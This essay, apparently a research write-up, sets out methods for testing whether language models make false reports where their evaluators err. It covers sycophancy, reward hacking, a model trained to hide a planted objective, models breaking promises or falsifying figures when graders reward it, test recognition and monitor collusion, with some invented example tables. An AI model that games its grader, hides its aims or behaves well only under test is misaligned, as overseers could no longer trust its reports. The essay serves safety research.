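The test also needs a control trained on the true reward. If the task includes an argument, the control should also learn to argue well. One way is to score its arguments with the same reward model but give the reward only when the answer is correct. If the control's wrong answers become as convincing as those of the model trained on the flawed reward, better writing is the likely cause, and that model need not have learned where people go wrong.

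Screening out inaccurate or careless evaluators makes the verdicts more reliable, but it also removes some of the people a model could most easily mislead. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for QuALITY and kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, particularly any who agreed blindly with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 after removing people who cheated or were very careless. An experimenter who wants to know how a model affects ordinary raters should recruit from the same population that supplied the training verdicts, and report results with and without such exclusions.

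Evaluators also improve with practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people judging whether an AI's answers were correct got better at telling right answers from wrong ones during the study, and accepted fewer wrong answers. They improved most when the AI's stated confidence was the reverse of what it should have been. If evaluators judged all of the initial model's answers before the trained model's, this learning could hide an increase in persuasion. Using new evaluators for each model would avoid the problem, and mixing the two models' answers in random order would spread the learning evenly between them.

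The experimenter needs to know where people go wrong before a model argues with them, to distinguish a model that persuades people of false claims from one that makes false claims where people are already mistaken. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people answering questions with a language model's help, asked participants for their answer and their confidence in it before they saw anything from the model. A separate group could do the same for this test. The questions most of them get wrong would form the blind spot, and the experimenter could then check whether the trained model's new errors fall there.

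The change in accepted errors then splits into two parts, one from the change in the mix of errors and one from the change in how often evaluators accept each kind. Suppose that in the earlier programming example, 50 of the 100 wrong programs now fail only on large inputs, up from 30. Evaluators still accept 80% of these, but they now accept 30% of the programs that fail on simple inputs, up from 10%. They accept 55 wrong programs in total, 24 more than before. At the old acceptance rates, the change in mix would have added 14. The other 10 come from the higher acceptance rate for programs that fail on simple inputs.

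For questions with arguments, the experimenter can also show some evaluators the trained model's wrong answer with the initial model's argument for it, and show others the answer alone. If people reject the answer without the trained model's argument, that argument was what persuaded people to accept it. If they still accept it, the model has chosen an answer that people already tend to believe.

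## Changing the evaluator to see whether the reports change

If a model's false reports depend on its evaluator, an evaluator that misses different mistakes should change which reports are false. An experimenter can test this by changing only the evaluator. The questions remain equally difficult, and any mistakes that the model and the evaluator shared before training stay the same, so neither can explain why a model accepts a faulty program under one evaluator and rejects it under another.

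The model's knowledge has to stay the same as well. The simplest way to ensure this is to change only the prompt's description of the evaluator, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a model accepts faulty programs when the prompt describes a careless evaluator, but tells them apart from correct ones when it describes a strict evaluator, the model must have been able to detect the faults in both cases. Retraining on another evaluator's verdicts is closer to how misreports would arise in practice, but it can destroy knowledge, so the experimenter has to measure knowledge again afterwards.

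### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to check a user's arithmetic. Each prompt gave a sum of two one-digit numbers and the user's answer, which was wrong about half the time. The model had to reply that the user was correct or incorrect. A simulated evaluator then gave a reward that depended on its suggestibility, s:

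| | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "correct" | the larger of 1 and s | s |
| Model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

When the user is wrong, telling the truth earns a reward of 1 and false agreement earns s, so agreeing earns more only if s is above 1. During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt stated s as a percentage of its maximum, so the labels ran from 33% to 100%, and the two answers earned the same reward at 67%. For the main test, the researchers set the label to 0%, which describes a stricter evaluator than any in training.

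They compared this model with one that saw no labels and one that saw shuffled labels, which had the same format but no connection to the reward. Each figure for a trained model is an average over nine runs.

| Model | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

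The false agreement figures seem to be shares of all questions, because the two figures for the untrained model add up to 100%. The untrained model therefore accepted about 95% of the wrong answers, and the model with correct labels accepted about 43%.

Harris and colleagues also tested each model with eleven labels between 0% and 100%. The model trained with correct labels gave more false agreement when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. Both comparison models gave a lot of false agreement whatever the label. The sums and the weights were the same throughout, so the description of the evaluator caused the change. The researchers did not separately check that the model could add one-digit numbers, but its better accuracy under strict labels shows that it often could.

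However, three of the nine runs with correct labels kept agreeing with wrong answers. If those three stayed near the untrained model's rate, the other six averaged roughly 10%, so the overall average of 21.6% describes neither group well. The researchers also chose which checkpoint to keep by testing at a label of 17%, so the strict labels had some influence on which model they kept.

The comparison models' failure to improve is less informative than it looks. Since s averaged 1, a model without a useful label received the same average reward for correcting a wrong user as for agreeing, so training did not favor a change in either direction.

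The result shows that a model can learn to vary its false reports with a description of its evaluator, but not that the model represents an evaluator. The model could have learned to check the sum when the number in the prompt is low and to agree when the number is high, which amounts to following an instruction. Shuffled labels rule out an effect of the extra text, but not this explanation. The same doubt applies to the names "Alice" and "Bob" in the quirky models' prompts.

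A harder version of the test would describe a weakness in the evaluator without implying an answer. For example, the prompt might say that the evaluator runs each program only on lists of up to three numbers. If the model then accepted programs that fail only on longer lists, and its reports followed several such weaknesses that were not in its training data, a rule linking a number to a reply could not explain the results.

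### Stating a false belief as the user

In a test for factual sycophancy, the user states a wrong answer and the experimenter measures how often the model adopts it. If the user represents the people whose approval the model was trained to win, this also tests whether the model follows a known evaluator error. The experimenter chooses the error and can ask the same question with the user wrong, right or silent. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, which gave a reason to expect models trained for approval to adopt users' errors.

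Agreement alone does not show that a model is following its evaluator, because the model may already have held the same wrong view. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the stated belief, and compares each prompt with a neutral version. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first records the model's answer without any context, then repeats the question with a short biography of the user and the user's preferred answer. This comparison separates accuracy from honesty, but the biographies present the user as an expert, for example as someone with a doctorate in mathematics. A model that defers to a mathematician about mathematics may just be treating the claimed expertise as evidence.

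*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) adds "uncertain" as a third answer. It counts the model's switches to the user's wrong answer from either a correct answer or "uncertain". Only a switch from a correct answer could be a misreport, because a model that answered "uncertain" had not shown that it knew the correct answer. The paper tracks switches from correct to "uncertain" separately, which would reveal whether a remedy reduces false agreement only by making the model noncommittal.

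#### Deference or updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked whether sycophancy depends on the user at all. They gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions that each had already answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible, and varied who endorsed it.

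Every type of source led some models to abandon the right answer. Experts, textbooks and lookup tools had this effect much more often than the user, who had it more often than a friend or another person with no stated credentials. When the prompt described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, models followed it more often at the higher percentages. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

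Shapira and colleagues then varied whether the user would see the answer and could respond, or only an independent grader would see it. The false belief moved the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models had not simply ignored the information about who would see the answer. The researchers checked this by asking them questions about it and giving them a side task in which the best choice depended on the audience.

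These results favour an innocent explanation, in which the model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight. But the audience test does not rule out that approval also matters during evaluation. In both conditions, the model was told that only factual correctness affected the score, so the user's mistaken verdict never counted. A fuller test would add a condition in which the user's approval determines the score. The user's claim would stay the same, so its weight as evidence could not explain any increase in false agreement.

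Experiments on two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also point towards updating. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights in each that contributed to giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models then gave in less often and performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks. But they also became less responsive to credible sources, even when a source would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. When they repeated the original selection with different examples, 70% to 85% were the same, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights but also on different ones.

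On a set of questions where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5's low rate of deference may therefore come partly from a tendency to keep its answer no matter who suggests another.

An experimenter can estimate how much of the effect is specific to the user by subtracting the rate at which models follow the same claim when it comes from a third party with no stated credentials. Even that part shows only that a model follows a mistake it has just read. A stated belief is easy to copy, like the weak labels that Burns and colleagues wrote into their prompts, so the test gives little evidence about whether a model would work out a mistake that nobody mentions.

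### Teaching a model about biases it is never rewarded for using

Researchers can also tell the model about many evaluator mistakes, reward it for exploiting some of them, and test it on the rest. If it exploits those too, it has learned something more general than the rewarded behaviours. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) used this method to build a model with a hidden objective, which teams of auditors then tried to discover.

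The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models. In one, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. In another, they penalize health advice that suggests seeing a doctor. Training then had three stages:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on about 520,000 generated documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the biases as real and said that users did not share them. Its average probability for the correct answer on a quiz about the documents rose from 42% to 90%.
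2. It trained on responses that exploited 47 of the biases. The researchers filtered out examples where any of the other five could have applied.
3. It went through reinforcement learning with a reward for exploiting the same 47. One of these was a bias against admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour, so this stage also taught the model to hide its objective.

The five test biases included adding a rhyme about the task after a requested poem and leaving climate change out of discussions of the environment. Marks and colleagues measured how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity.

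| Stage | 47 rewarded biases | 5 test biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After training on example responses | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Reading about the biases had little effect until the model was rewarded for exploiting some biases, after which it began to exploit the test biases too. Without the documents, the same training left the rate at which it exploited the test biases at 20%, so the increase depended mostly on what the model had learned about reward models. Two other ways of dividing the biases gave similar results.

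Leakage is one possible alternative explanation for the increased use of the test biases. A manual review found a few training examples that used a test bias despite the filter. In another run, Marks and colleagues skipped the example responses and used only reinforcement learning, and use of the test biases still increased. The leaked examples were therefore not necessary for the increase, but reinforcement learning could still have rewarded responses that used a test bias alongside a rewarded one.

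The model might also have learned to do any strange thing it read about, whoever preferred it. To check this, the researchers put a news article about a new bias in the prompt and asked an unrelated question. Some articles attributed the bias to reward models, and others to groups such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Over training, the model became more likely to adopt a reward model's bias than anyone else's. This control is useful for any test that describes an evaluator, because a model that only follows suggestions should respond equally to people who don't grade it. However, the difference also grew somewhat in the run without the documents, and the researchers could not explain why.

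#### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. They used 46 biases for the main training and held out five. The remaining bias, about hiding the objective, had its own training stage, so the division matches the original.

They used direct preference optimization instead of reinforcement learning, training the model on pairs of responses in which one exploited more biases than the other. The model then used both the rewarded biases and the test biases more often. When they trained it only on the high-reward responses, it used the test biases less than it had after training on the documents. They suggest that the filter missed some examples in which a response could have used a test bias but did not, and that these examples taught the model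 to avoid that bias. Training on pairs would largely cancel this effect, because usually neither response in a pair used the test bias.

The replication was less successful on new biases described in the prompt. Llama adopted the biases of reward models only slightly more than those of other groups, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped, whereas the difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku had grown by 11 percentage points. The replication therefore supports the finding that exploitation spreads to unrewarded biases, but it is weaker evidence against the explanation that the model learned to act out the documents.

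Neither experiment shows how likely this is in ordinary training. The example responses came from a model instructed to maximize the reward model's score, so the researchers taught the objective fairly directly. Also, adding chocolate to a recipe makes the answer bad, but it isn't a false report. A version that tests for false reports would teach the model that its evaluator wrongly accepts certain claims, confirm that the model knows those claims are false, and leave some of them out of the rewarded training.

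### Swapping beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used documents to change a model's beliefs without rewarding any behaviour. They made two copies of a model. One read that the grader prefers some feature f and that another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

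gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. Changing only the grader's preference failed in early trials because of what the researchers call belief transfer. For example, a model trained to please the leadership read that European law favoured a coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. Giving the two parties opposite preferences prevents that inference.

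The researchers tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can then finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
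| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify figures in regulatory reports, is closer to a misreport. The gap was again small early and large late.

Using documents avoids a problem with descriptions in the prompt, which models can recognize as a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models doing this when the prompt stated a conflict between users and graders. One of these models chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice. A test based on prompts could therefore miss the behaviour it was meant to detect.

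The documents described situations similar to the promise task, and the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, since models did not always recall the documents while working. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, another to please the user and a third to please the leadership. The gaps were usually consistent with the party each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users on three of four sets of tasks. The results show that honesty can depend on what a model believes its grader rewards, but not that false reports move from one factual blind spot to another.

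### Crossing two evaluators

A direct test would use two evaluators that miss different faults. For example, evaluator A tries only small inputs, so it accepts programs that fail only on large ones. Evaluator B tries large inputs but never an empty list, so it accepts programs that fail only on an empty list. The experimenter trains two copies of one model on the same programs, one with A's verdicts and the other with B's. Both copies then judge 200 new programs with each kind of fault.

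The table shows invented results. Each percentage is the share of faulty programs that the model calls correct.

| Cause | Trained on A, large-input faults | Trained on A, empty-list faults | Trained on B, large-input faults | Trained on B, empty-list faults | Crossed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80 points |
| Ignorance | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0 points |
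| General bias towards "correct" | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 0 points |

The last column comes from

crossed difference = (A's copy on large-input faults − A's copy on empty-list faults) − (B's copy on large-input faults − B's copy on empty-list faults)

For imitation, the crossed difference is (60 − 10) − (20 − 50) = 80 points. Large-input faults are harder to spot in this example, but that adds the same amount to both copies' errors, so it cancels out in the subtraction. A general habit of saying "correct" cancels out for the same reason. Half of the crossed difference, or 40 points, is the average increase in false reports in an evaluator's own blind spot.

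With 200 programs in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 80 points is about 12 points, assuming the groups are independent. This doesn't include variation between training runs, which was large in Harris and colleagues' experiment.

The crossed pattern could still come from ignorance, because A's verdicts never mark a large-input fault as a fault, and A's copy might lose the ability to detect one. To rule this out, the experimenter can train a single model on both sets of verdicts, with each prompt naming the evaluator who will judge the report, and then show it the same faulty program twice, once with each name. If the model regularly rejects large-input faults when the prompt names B and accepts them when it names A, it can still detect them. The table's predictions stay the same, with the two names in place of the two copies.

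The model could still be treating the evaluator's name as a cue for one of two learned habits. To test this, the experimenter can introduce evaluator C, who played no part in training and never tries negative numbers. The prompt describes how C tests programs but not what to report about them. If the model starts making false reports about programs that fail only on negative numbers, that would mean it had used the description to predict C's mistakes. In a control prompt, C is a colleague who will not judge the report, and the false reports should disappear.

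If the model's reports don't change when the prompt introduces C, the experimenter should ask the model which programs C would wrongly accept. If the model can't answer, it hasn't understood which mistakes C makes, so its accurate reports don't show that it would stay accurate if it understood them.

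## Judging what a result says about adversarial structure

If a model misreports where its evaluator errs, people may call the gap between its knowledge and its reports adversarial. The word can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence:

- **Concentration:** the misreports fall mainly where the evaluator errs, even after controls for difficulty.
- **Dependence:** the misreports change with the model's picture of the evaluator, meaning what it has learned or read about them.
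- **Adaptation:** when evaluators add a check that would expose the misreports, the model changes its answers, or the evidence it gives for them, so that they pass the new check too.

Concentration is the weakest claim and adaptation the strongest. None of them is a claim about motive.

Suppose a model calls 120 of 200 programs correct although it knows those 120 fail on lists of more than three numbers. The evaluators then announce that they will ask for each program's output on a list of ten numbers. A model with a fixed habit would still call about 120 programs correct, but the outputs it gave would expose the faults. A model whose reports depend on the evaluator might now admit most of the faults. An adaptive model might still make 100 false reports and support each one by inventing the output a correct program would produce. The experimenter would have to check that the model can work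 out the real outputs, since a wrong output could be a miscalculation.

Selection could explain the invented outputs if they appear only after further training against the new check, but if they appear as soon as the prompt describes the check, the model has probably worked out what would pass.

Anthropic raises a similar concern about monitors, which are AI systems that screen another system's actions. A monitor's failures might be concentrated in the episodes where the other system misbehaves, because that system subverts the monitor or colludes with it. A probe can also serve as a new check, but if it stops flagging false reports, that is weak evidence that the model has adapted. Anthropic warns that probes trained on artificial examples may fail on a model's own outputs, which could happen without any adaptation.

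### What each result supports

| Result | Favours | Makes unlikely | Leaves open | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's errors overlap with the evaluator's, without other controls | No single explanation | Random noise | Ignorance, shared mistakes, imitation, selection, deception | None |
| Misreports in the blind spot rise more than in a copy trained on correct labels | Imitation or selection | Noise, ignorance, mistakes shared before training | Deception | Concentration |
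| Wrong answers that pass were already common before training | Selection, if training makes them more common | A newly learned error rule | Ignorance | Concentration, if the model knows the right answers |
| Two copies with different evaluators each err in their own evaluator's blind spot | Imitation or selection | Shared difficulty, a general bias towards "correct" | Lost knowledge, deception | Concentration, if the knowledge survived |
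| One model's reports switch with the evaluator named in the prompt | Imitation tied to a name | Ignorance | A learned cue, deception | A weak form of dependence |
| Reports follow a new evaluator's described weakness, but only if that person will judge them | Prediction of the evaluator | A learned cue, a fixed habit | Deception | Dependence |
| False reports pass a newly announced check without retraining | Deception, or a general skill at predicting graders | Selection, imitation of one fixed evaluator | Which of these two it is | Adaptation |
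| Misreports are no more common in the blind spot | Honest reporting there | Strong imitation, if the model can predict the evaluator | Other blind spots, recognition of the test | None |

Measuring overlap or training on planted errors can show concentration at most, because the evaluator stays the same throughout. Showing dependence requires changing what the model believes about the evaluator, and showing adaptation requires testing the model with a check it did not see in training.

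### What planted errors show

When an experimenter swaps the labels on every long program and the model starts misjudging new long programs, the model has learned a blind spot, but this does not show that ordinary training would teach it one. The experimenter picked a rule that the model could represent and applied it to every long program, so no labels contradicted it. Real evaluators' mistakes may be harder to describe, and different evaluators often make different ones.

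Measuring how often real evaluators make a mistake helps connect results from planted errors to training on human labels. Suppose a model copies a planted rule when 80% of the labels in the class are wrong, but not when 50% are. If people accept 85% of the programs that fail only on large inputs, we would expect the model to copy that mistake. If they accept only 40%, the model should mostly learn the truth about these programs. Both predictions still need to be tested with human labels.

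Burns and colleagues note that it is easy to find patterns of error that student models recover from well, such as random noise, but that these differ from the human errors that ultimately matter. They suggest checking whether results stay similar when third-grade children supervise the strongest models. They also call one type of planted error "adversarial bias", but "adversarial" there describes how the experimenter chose the labels. A student model can learn from such labels without being adaptive or relying on any representation of its evaluator.

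### What a null result leaves open

A model with no extra misreports in the blind spot may be reporting honestly. But the rule may have been too hard to learn from the data, or the model may be too weak to predict people's mistakes.

A model may report honestly in the evaluator's blind spot because it can't predict the evaluator's mistakes or because it doesn't imitate them. To tell which, the experimenter can ask the model to predict the evaluator's verdicts. If it predicts 110 of 200 verdicts in the blind spot correctly, it is close to guessing, so its honest reports are weak evidence about a more capable model. If it predicts 190 correctly and still reports the truth about all 200 programs, it did not imitate the evaluator even though imitation would have earned it more reward.

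The experimenter should also run the whole procedure on a model trained with an obvious planted rule. If it finds no misreports there either, it may not be sensitive enough to detect them in any model.

### Easy imitation and leaked knowledge

Burns and colleagues list two important differences between their experiments and a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves.

**Imitating people may be easier.** Models trained on human writing will probably become very good at predicting what people think and say. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Copying may therefore be rarer in these experiments than it would be with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two models equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor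 will generalize worse. An experimenter could test this by comparing two equally accurate copies of a model, only one of which has been trained on the evaluators' writing.

The students had probably read human answers to many of the test questions during pretraining, and such knowledge may be easier to extract than something a model has worked out itself that no person has written down. Burns and colleagues expect this exposure to help prompting more than fine-tuning.

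Their experiment with AlexNet avoided this leak, but it didn't solve the problem of easy imitation, because image models have no special ability to predict AlexNet's mistakes.

Both differences could make current results too optimistic. Because of easy imitation, tests may underestimate how often future models will misreport, and because of leaked knowledge, they may overestimate how well elicitation methods will work. Neither is a reason to dismiss evidence that a model already copies its evaluator's errors.

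Burns and colleagues' wider plan for supervising advanced models also assumes that pretrained models have no long-term goals and therefore do not try to deceive. Their experiments are relevant to concentration but were not designed to detect adaptation.

### The worst-case argument

Even an experiment on the right model with real human evaluators would have a limit. To score a report, the tester needs a correct answer from some source, such as a group of experts. Now imagine a reporter that always gives the answer those experts would give, whether or not the model itself believes it:

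1. On any question that the tester can score correctly, the experts' answer is true.
2. The reporter that simulates the experts gives this answer. If the model knows the truth, so does the direct translator.
3. Both reporters therefore get the same score on any test made up of such questions, including questions that ordinary evaluators get wrong.
4. They differ only where the experts are wrong or have no answer, and the tester cannot score those questions correctly.

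The expert simulator is a human simulator that predicts the answers of experts instead of ordinary evaluators. When reports are scored against the experts' answers, it can even outscore the direct translator, which reports honestly. Suppose that ordinary evaluators misjudge 200 of 1,000 programs, the experts misjudge only 10, all among those 200, and the model knows the truth about every program. A simulator of ordinary evaluators then matches the experts on 810 programs, the direct translator on 990, and the expert simulator on all 1,000.

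The problem remains when we look inside the model. A probe trained on the experts' answers could learn to read the model's prediction of those answers instead of the model's own belief, since the two agree wherever the experts are right.

The argument shows that such a reporter is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one. The expert simulator matches 810 of the ordinary evaluators' 1,000 verdicts, hardly more than the direct translator's 800, while the simulator of ordinary evaluators matches all of them. Training only on those verdicts therefore favours the simulator of ordinary evaluators. The expert simulator becomes more likely if developers train on the experts' answers, or keep choosing whichever method best matches those answers.

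### No misreports in 300 items

The limit also applies to statistical guarantees. If a model misreports with probability p on each of 300 independent items, the chance of seeing no misreports is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.0099, so observing no misreports gives an upper bound of about 1% on the misreport rate at 95% confidence.

This bound assumes that the model knows the answers to all 300 items. If there is evidence of this for only 180, the bound rises to 1.7%. If the items come from three blind spots, with 100 from each, the bound for each blind spot is about 3%.

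The result puts no upper bound on how often the model misreports in blind spots outside the sample. Suppose the sampled blind spots account for 80% of the evaluator's mistakes. The model could misreport on all of the other 20%. With the misreports still possible in the sampled blind spots included, its misreport rate over all the mistakes could be as high as about 21%.

Adding items from the same blind spots would barely lower that figure, so the experimenter needs to sample more blind spots. If ten are drawn at random from a long list and none shows misreports, up to 26% of the blind spots on the list could still produce them, at the same confidence. Lowering this to 5% requires 59 blind spots with no misreports, even if the test never overlooks one. The list can include only blind spots that someone has noticed.

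### Errors that all judges share

When no better source is available, experimenters may ask several AI judges and treat their agreement as the truth. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. They treat each score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a fixed offset for that judge and question, and an error. Adding any amount h to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged:

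score = quality + offset + error = (quality + h) + offset + (error − h)

Suppose three judges all give answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 4. The scores could be exactly right, or A's true quality could be 4 and B's 8, with every judge overrating A and underrating B by 4 points. It's impossible to calculate which is true from the scores alone.

Disagreement between judges does not reveal the shared error either. If each judge's error has a shared part c and an independent part u, then for J judges

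variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

With four judges and both variances equal to 1, the average error has a variance of 1.25 and the expected disagreement is 0.75. Without the shared error, the variance would be 0.25, but the expected disagreement would still be 0.75. With the shared error, even 100 judges would only reduce the variance to 1.01.

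In Afrin and Shihab's audit of real models, averaging four judges reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. Panels still helped when judges picked the best of several solutions to school mathematics problems. Five judges together overrated their choice less than single judges did, and picked slightly better solutions. The model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

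An outside measure of quality can reveal errors that all the judges share, but random mistakes in the measure look exactly like such errors. In theory, a second outside measure solves this if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. However, when Afrin and Shihab compared two learned measures, they found a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also derived a statistical guarantee for real tasks, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise version would need about 100,000 pairs.

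If a test of misreports relies on AI judges for the truth, and those judges share a mistake with the evaluator that supplied the training verdicts, the test will count a misreport as a correct answer.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell when researchers are testing it could report honestly in tests and follow its evaluator's mistakes elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models separated the two with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. One of the 20 questions the researchers could use was whether the person asking already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. In many items of a misreport test, the person asking would seem to know this.

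The result measures what a model can do when questioned directly, which it may not do unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research finding that the ability to recognize a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. It also cites evidence that models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the behaviour of six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in production. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A misreport test should therefore avoid revealing that it measures honesty,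 which is difficult when the prompt has to describe an evaluator's weakness.

Newer models may respond to less explicit hints. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invited cheating, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, which come from a single task, very tentative. In other tasks, Fable 5.2 misdescribed numbers in its own code so convincingly that peralice at first suspected the grader was raising false alarms. These false reports misled a reader, but there is no evidence that an evaluator's mistakes in training caused them.

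Researchers have also directly changed whether models are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. But developers do not always measure the effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

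A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens a null result more than a positive one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The same applies to misreports, though a model that takes the description of an evaluator as a role-playing exercise may give the evaluator's answer because it thinks the exercise calls for it.

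Realistic tasks reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that if a test uses the same kinds of task as real use, any suspicion the tasks arouse should also arise in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues real conversations, with identifying details removed. To test for misreports, an experimenter could replay code reviews in which a fault came to light only months later, so that the experimenter knows about a fault that nobody in the original conversation knew about.

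### What the tests can still do

The worst-case argument limits what a passed test proves, but one well-designed experiment can still refute the claim that a method reliably recovers what a model knows. If a model can be shown to know the faults in 200 programs, and an elicitation method returns the evaluator's false label on 150 of them, the method has failed on those 150. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the model would behave where nobody can check.

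Developers can also use these tests to compare methods. If another method returns the false label on only 20 of the same 200 programs, it is the better choice for this blind spot. Its advantage might disappear on questions that no tester can settle, but the comparison is still a better reason to choose it than accuracy over all programs.

Repeating a test on models of different sizes can reveal a trend before it becomes dangerous. Suppose models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters can predict 60%, 75% and 90% of people's mistaken verdicts. If their misreport rates are 2%, 8% and 20%, the models seem to copy people's mistakes more as they get better at predicting them. If all three rates stay at 2%, the larger models are not using that ability to misreport, at least on this test. The experimenter should also measure how often each model recognizes the test, because the rates could stay low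 if larger models are better at spotting tests.

Testing a model on evaluators' blind spots that were held out from training narrows the gap between the questions people can check and those they can't. A good design uses evaluators of increasing skill. For example, developers could train a model on students' verdicts, choose between methods using professional programmers' answers, and run a full test suite once at the end. A reporter that simulates the students would fail where the programmers know better, and one that simulates the programmers would fail where the test suite finds faults they miss. To pass at every level, a dishonest reporter would have to simulate a judge as good as the test suite.

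If honest reporting carries over from each level of evaluator skill to the next, there is some reason to expect it to also carry over to questions that no available evaluator can settle. This extrapolation is more convincing if the pattern has held across several kinds of task and several large increases in skill.

### When to accept a claim

Burns and colleagues advise researchers to list the assumptions behind their results and test how much the results depend on them. The following criteria apply that advice to studies of misreports.

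Accept a claim of **concentration** if:

- The correct answers come from a better source than the evaluator, and not just from agreement between similar judges.
- There is evidence that the model still knows the answers it misreports, from a method that did not learn from the evaluator's labels.
- The model received the information it needed to answer, unlike the model trained on shortened stories in Wen and colleagues' study.
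- Misreports in the blind spot rise more than in copies trained on correct labels and on random errors, over several training runs.

A claim of dependence is justified if the false reports also follow the described weakness of an evaluator who played no part in training, and disappear when that evaluator will not judge the report.

A claim of adaptation is acceptable if the model also defeats a new check without being trained against it, and can be shown to have had the answer that the check was meant to elicit.

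A finding that misreports are rare applies only to the blind spots tested. It is credible only if the model can predict the evaluator's mistakes in those blind spots, the same procedure detects planted misreports, and there is evidence that recognizing the test did not change the model's reports.

To support claims about ordinary training, a study needs verdicts from the evaluators that developers use. If it also makes claims about more capable models, it needs results at several model sizes and an explanation of how those results could change if imitation becomes easier and knowledge becomes less accessible.
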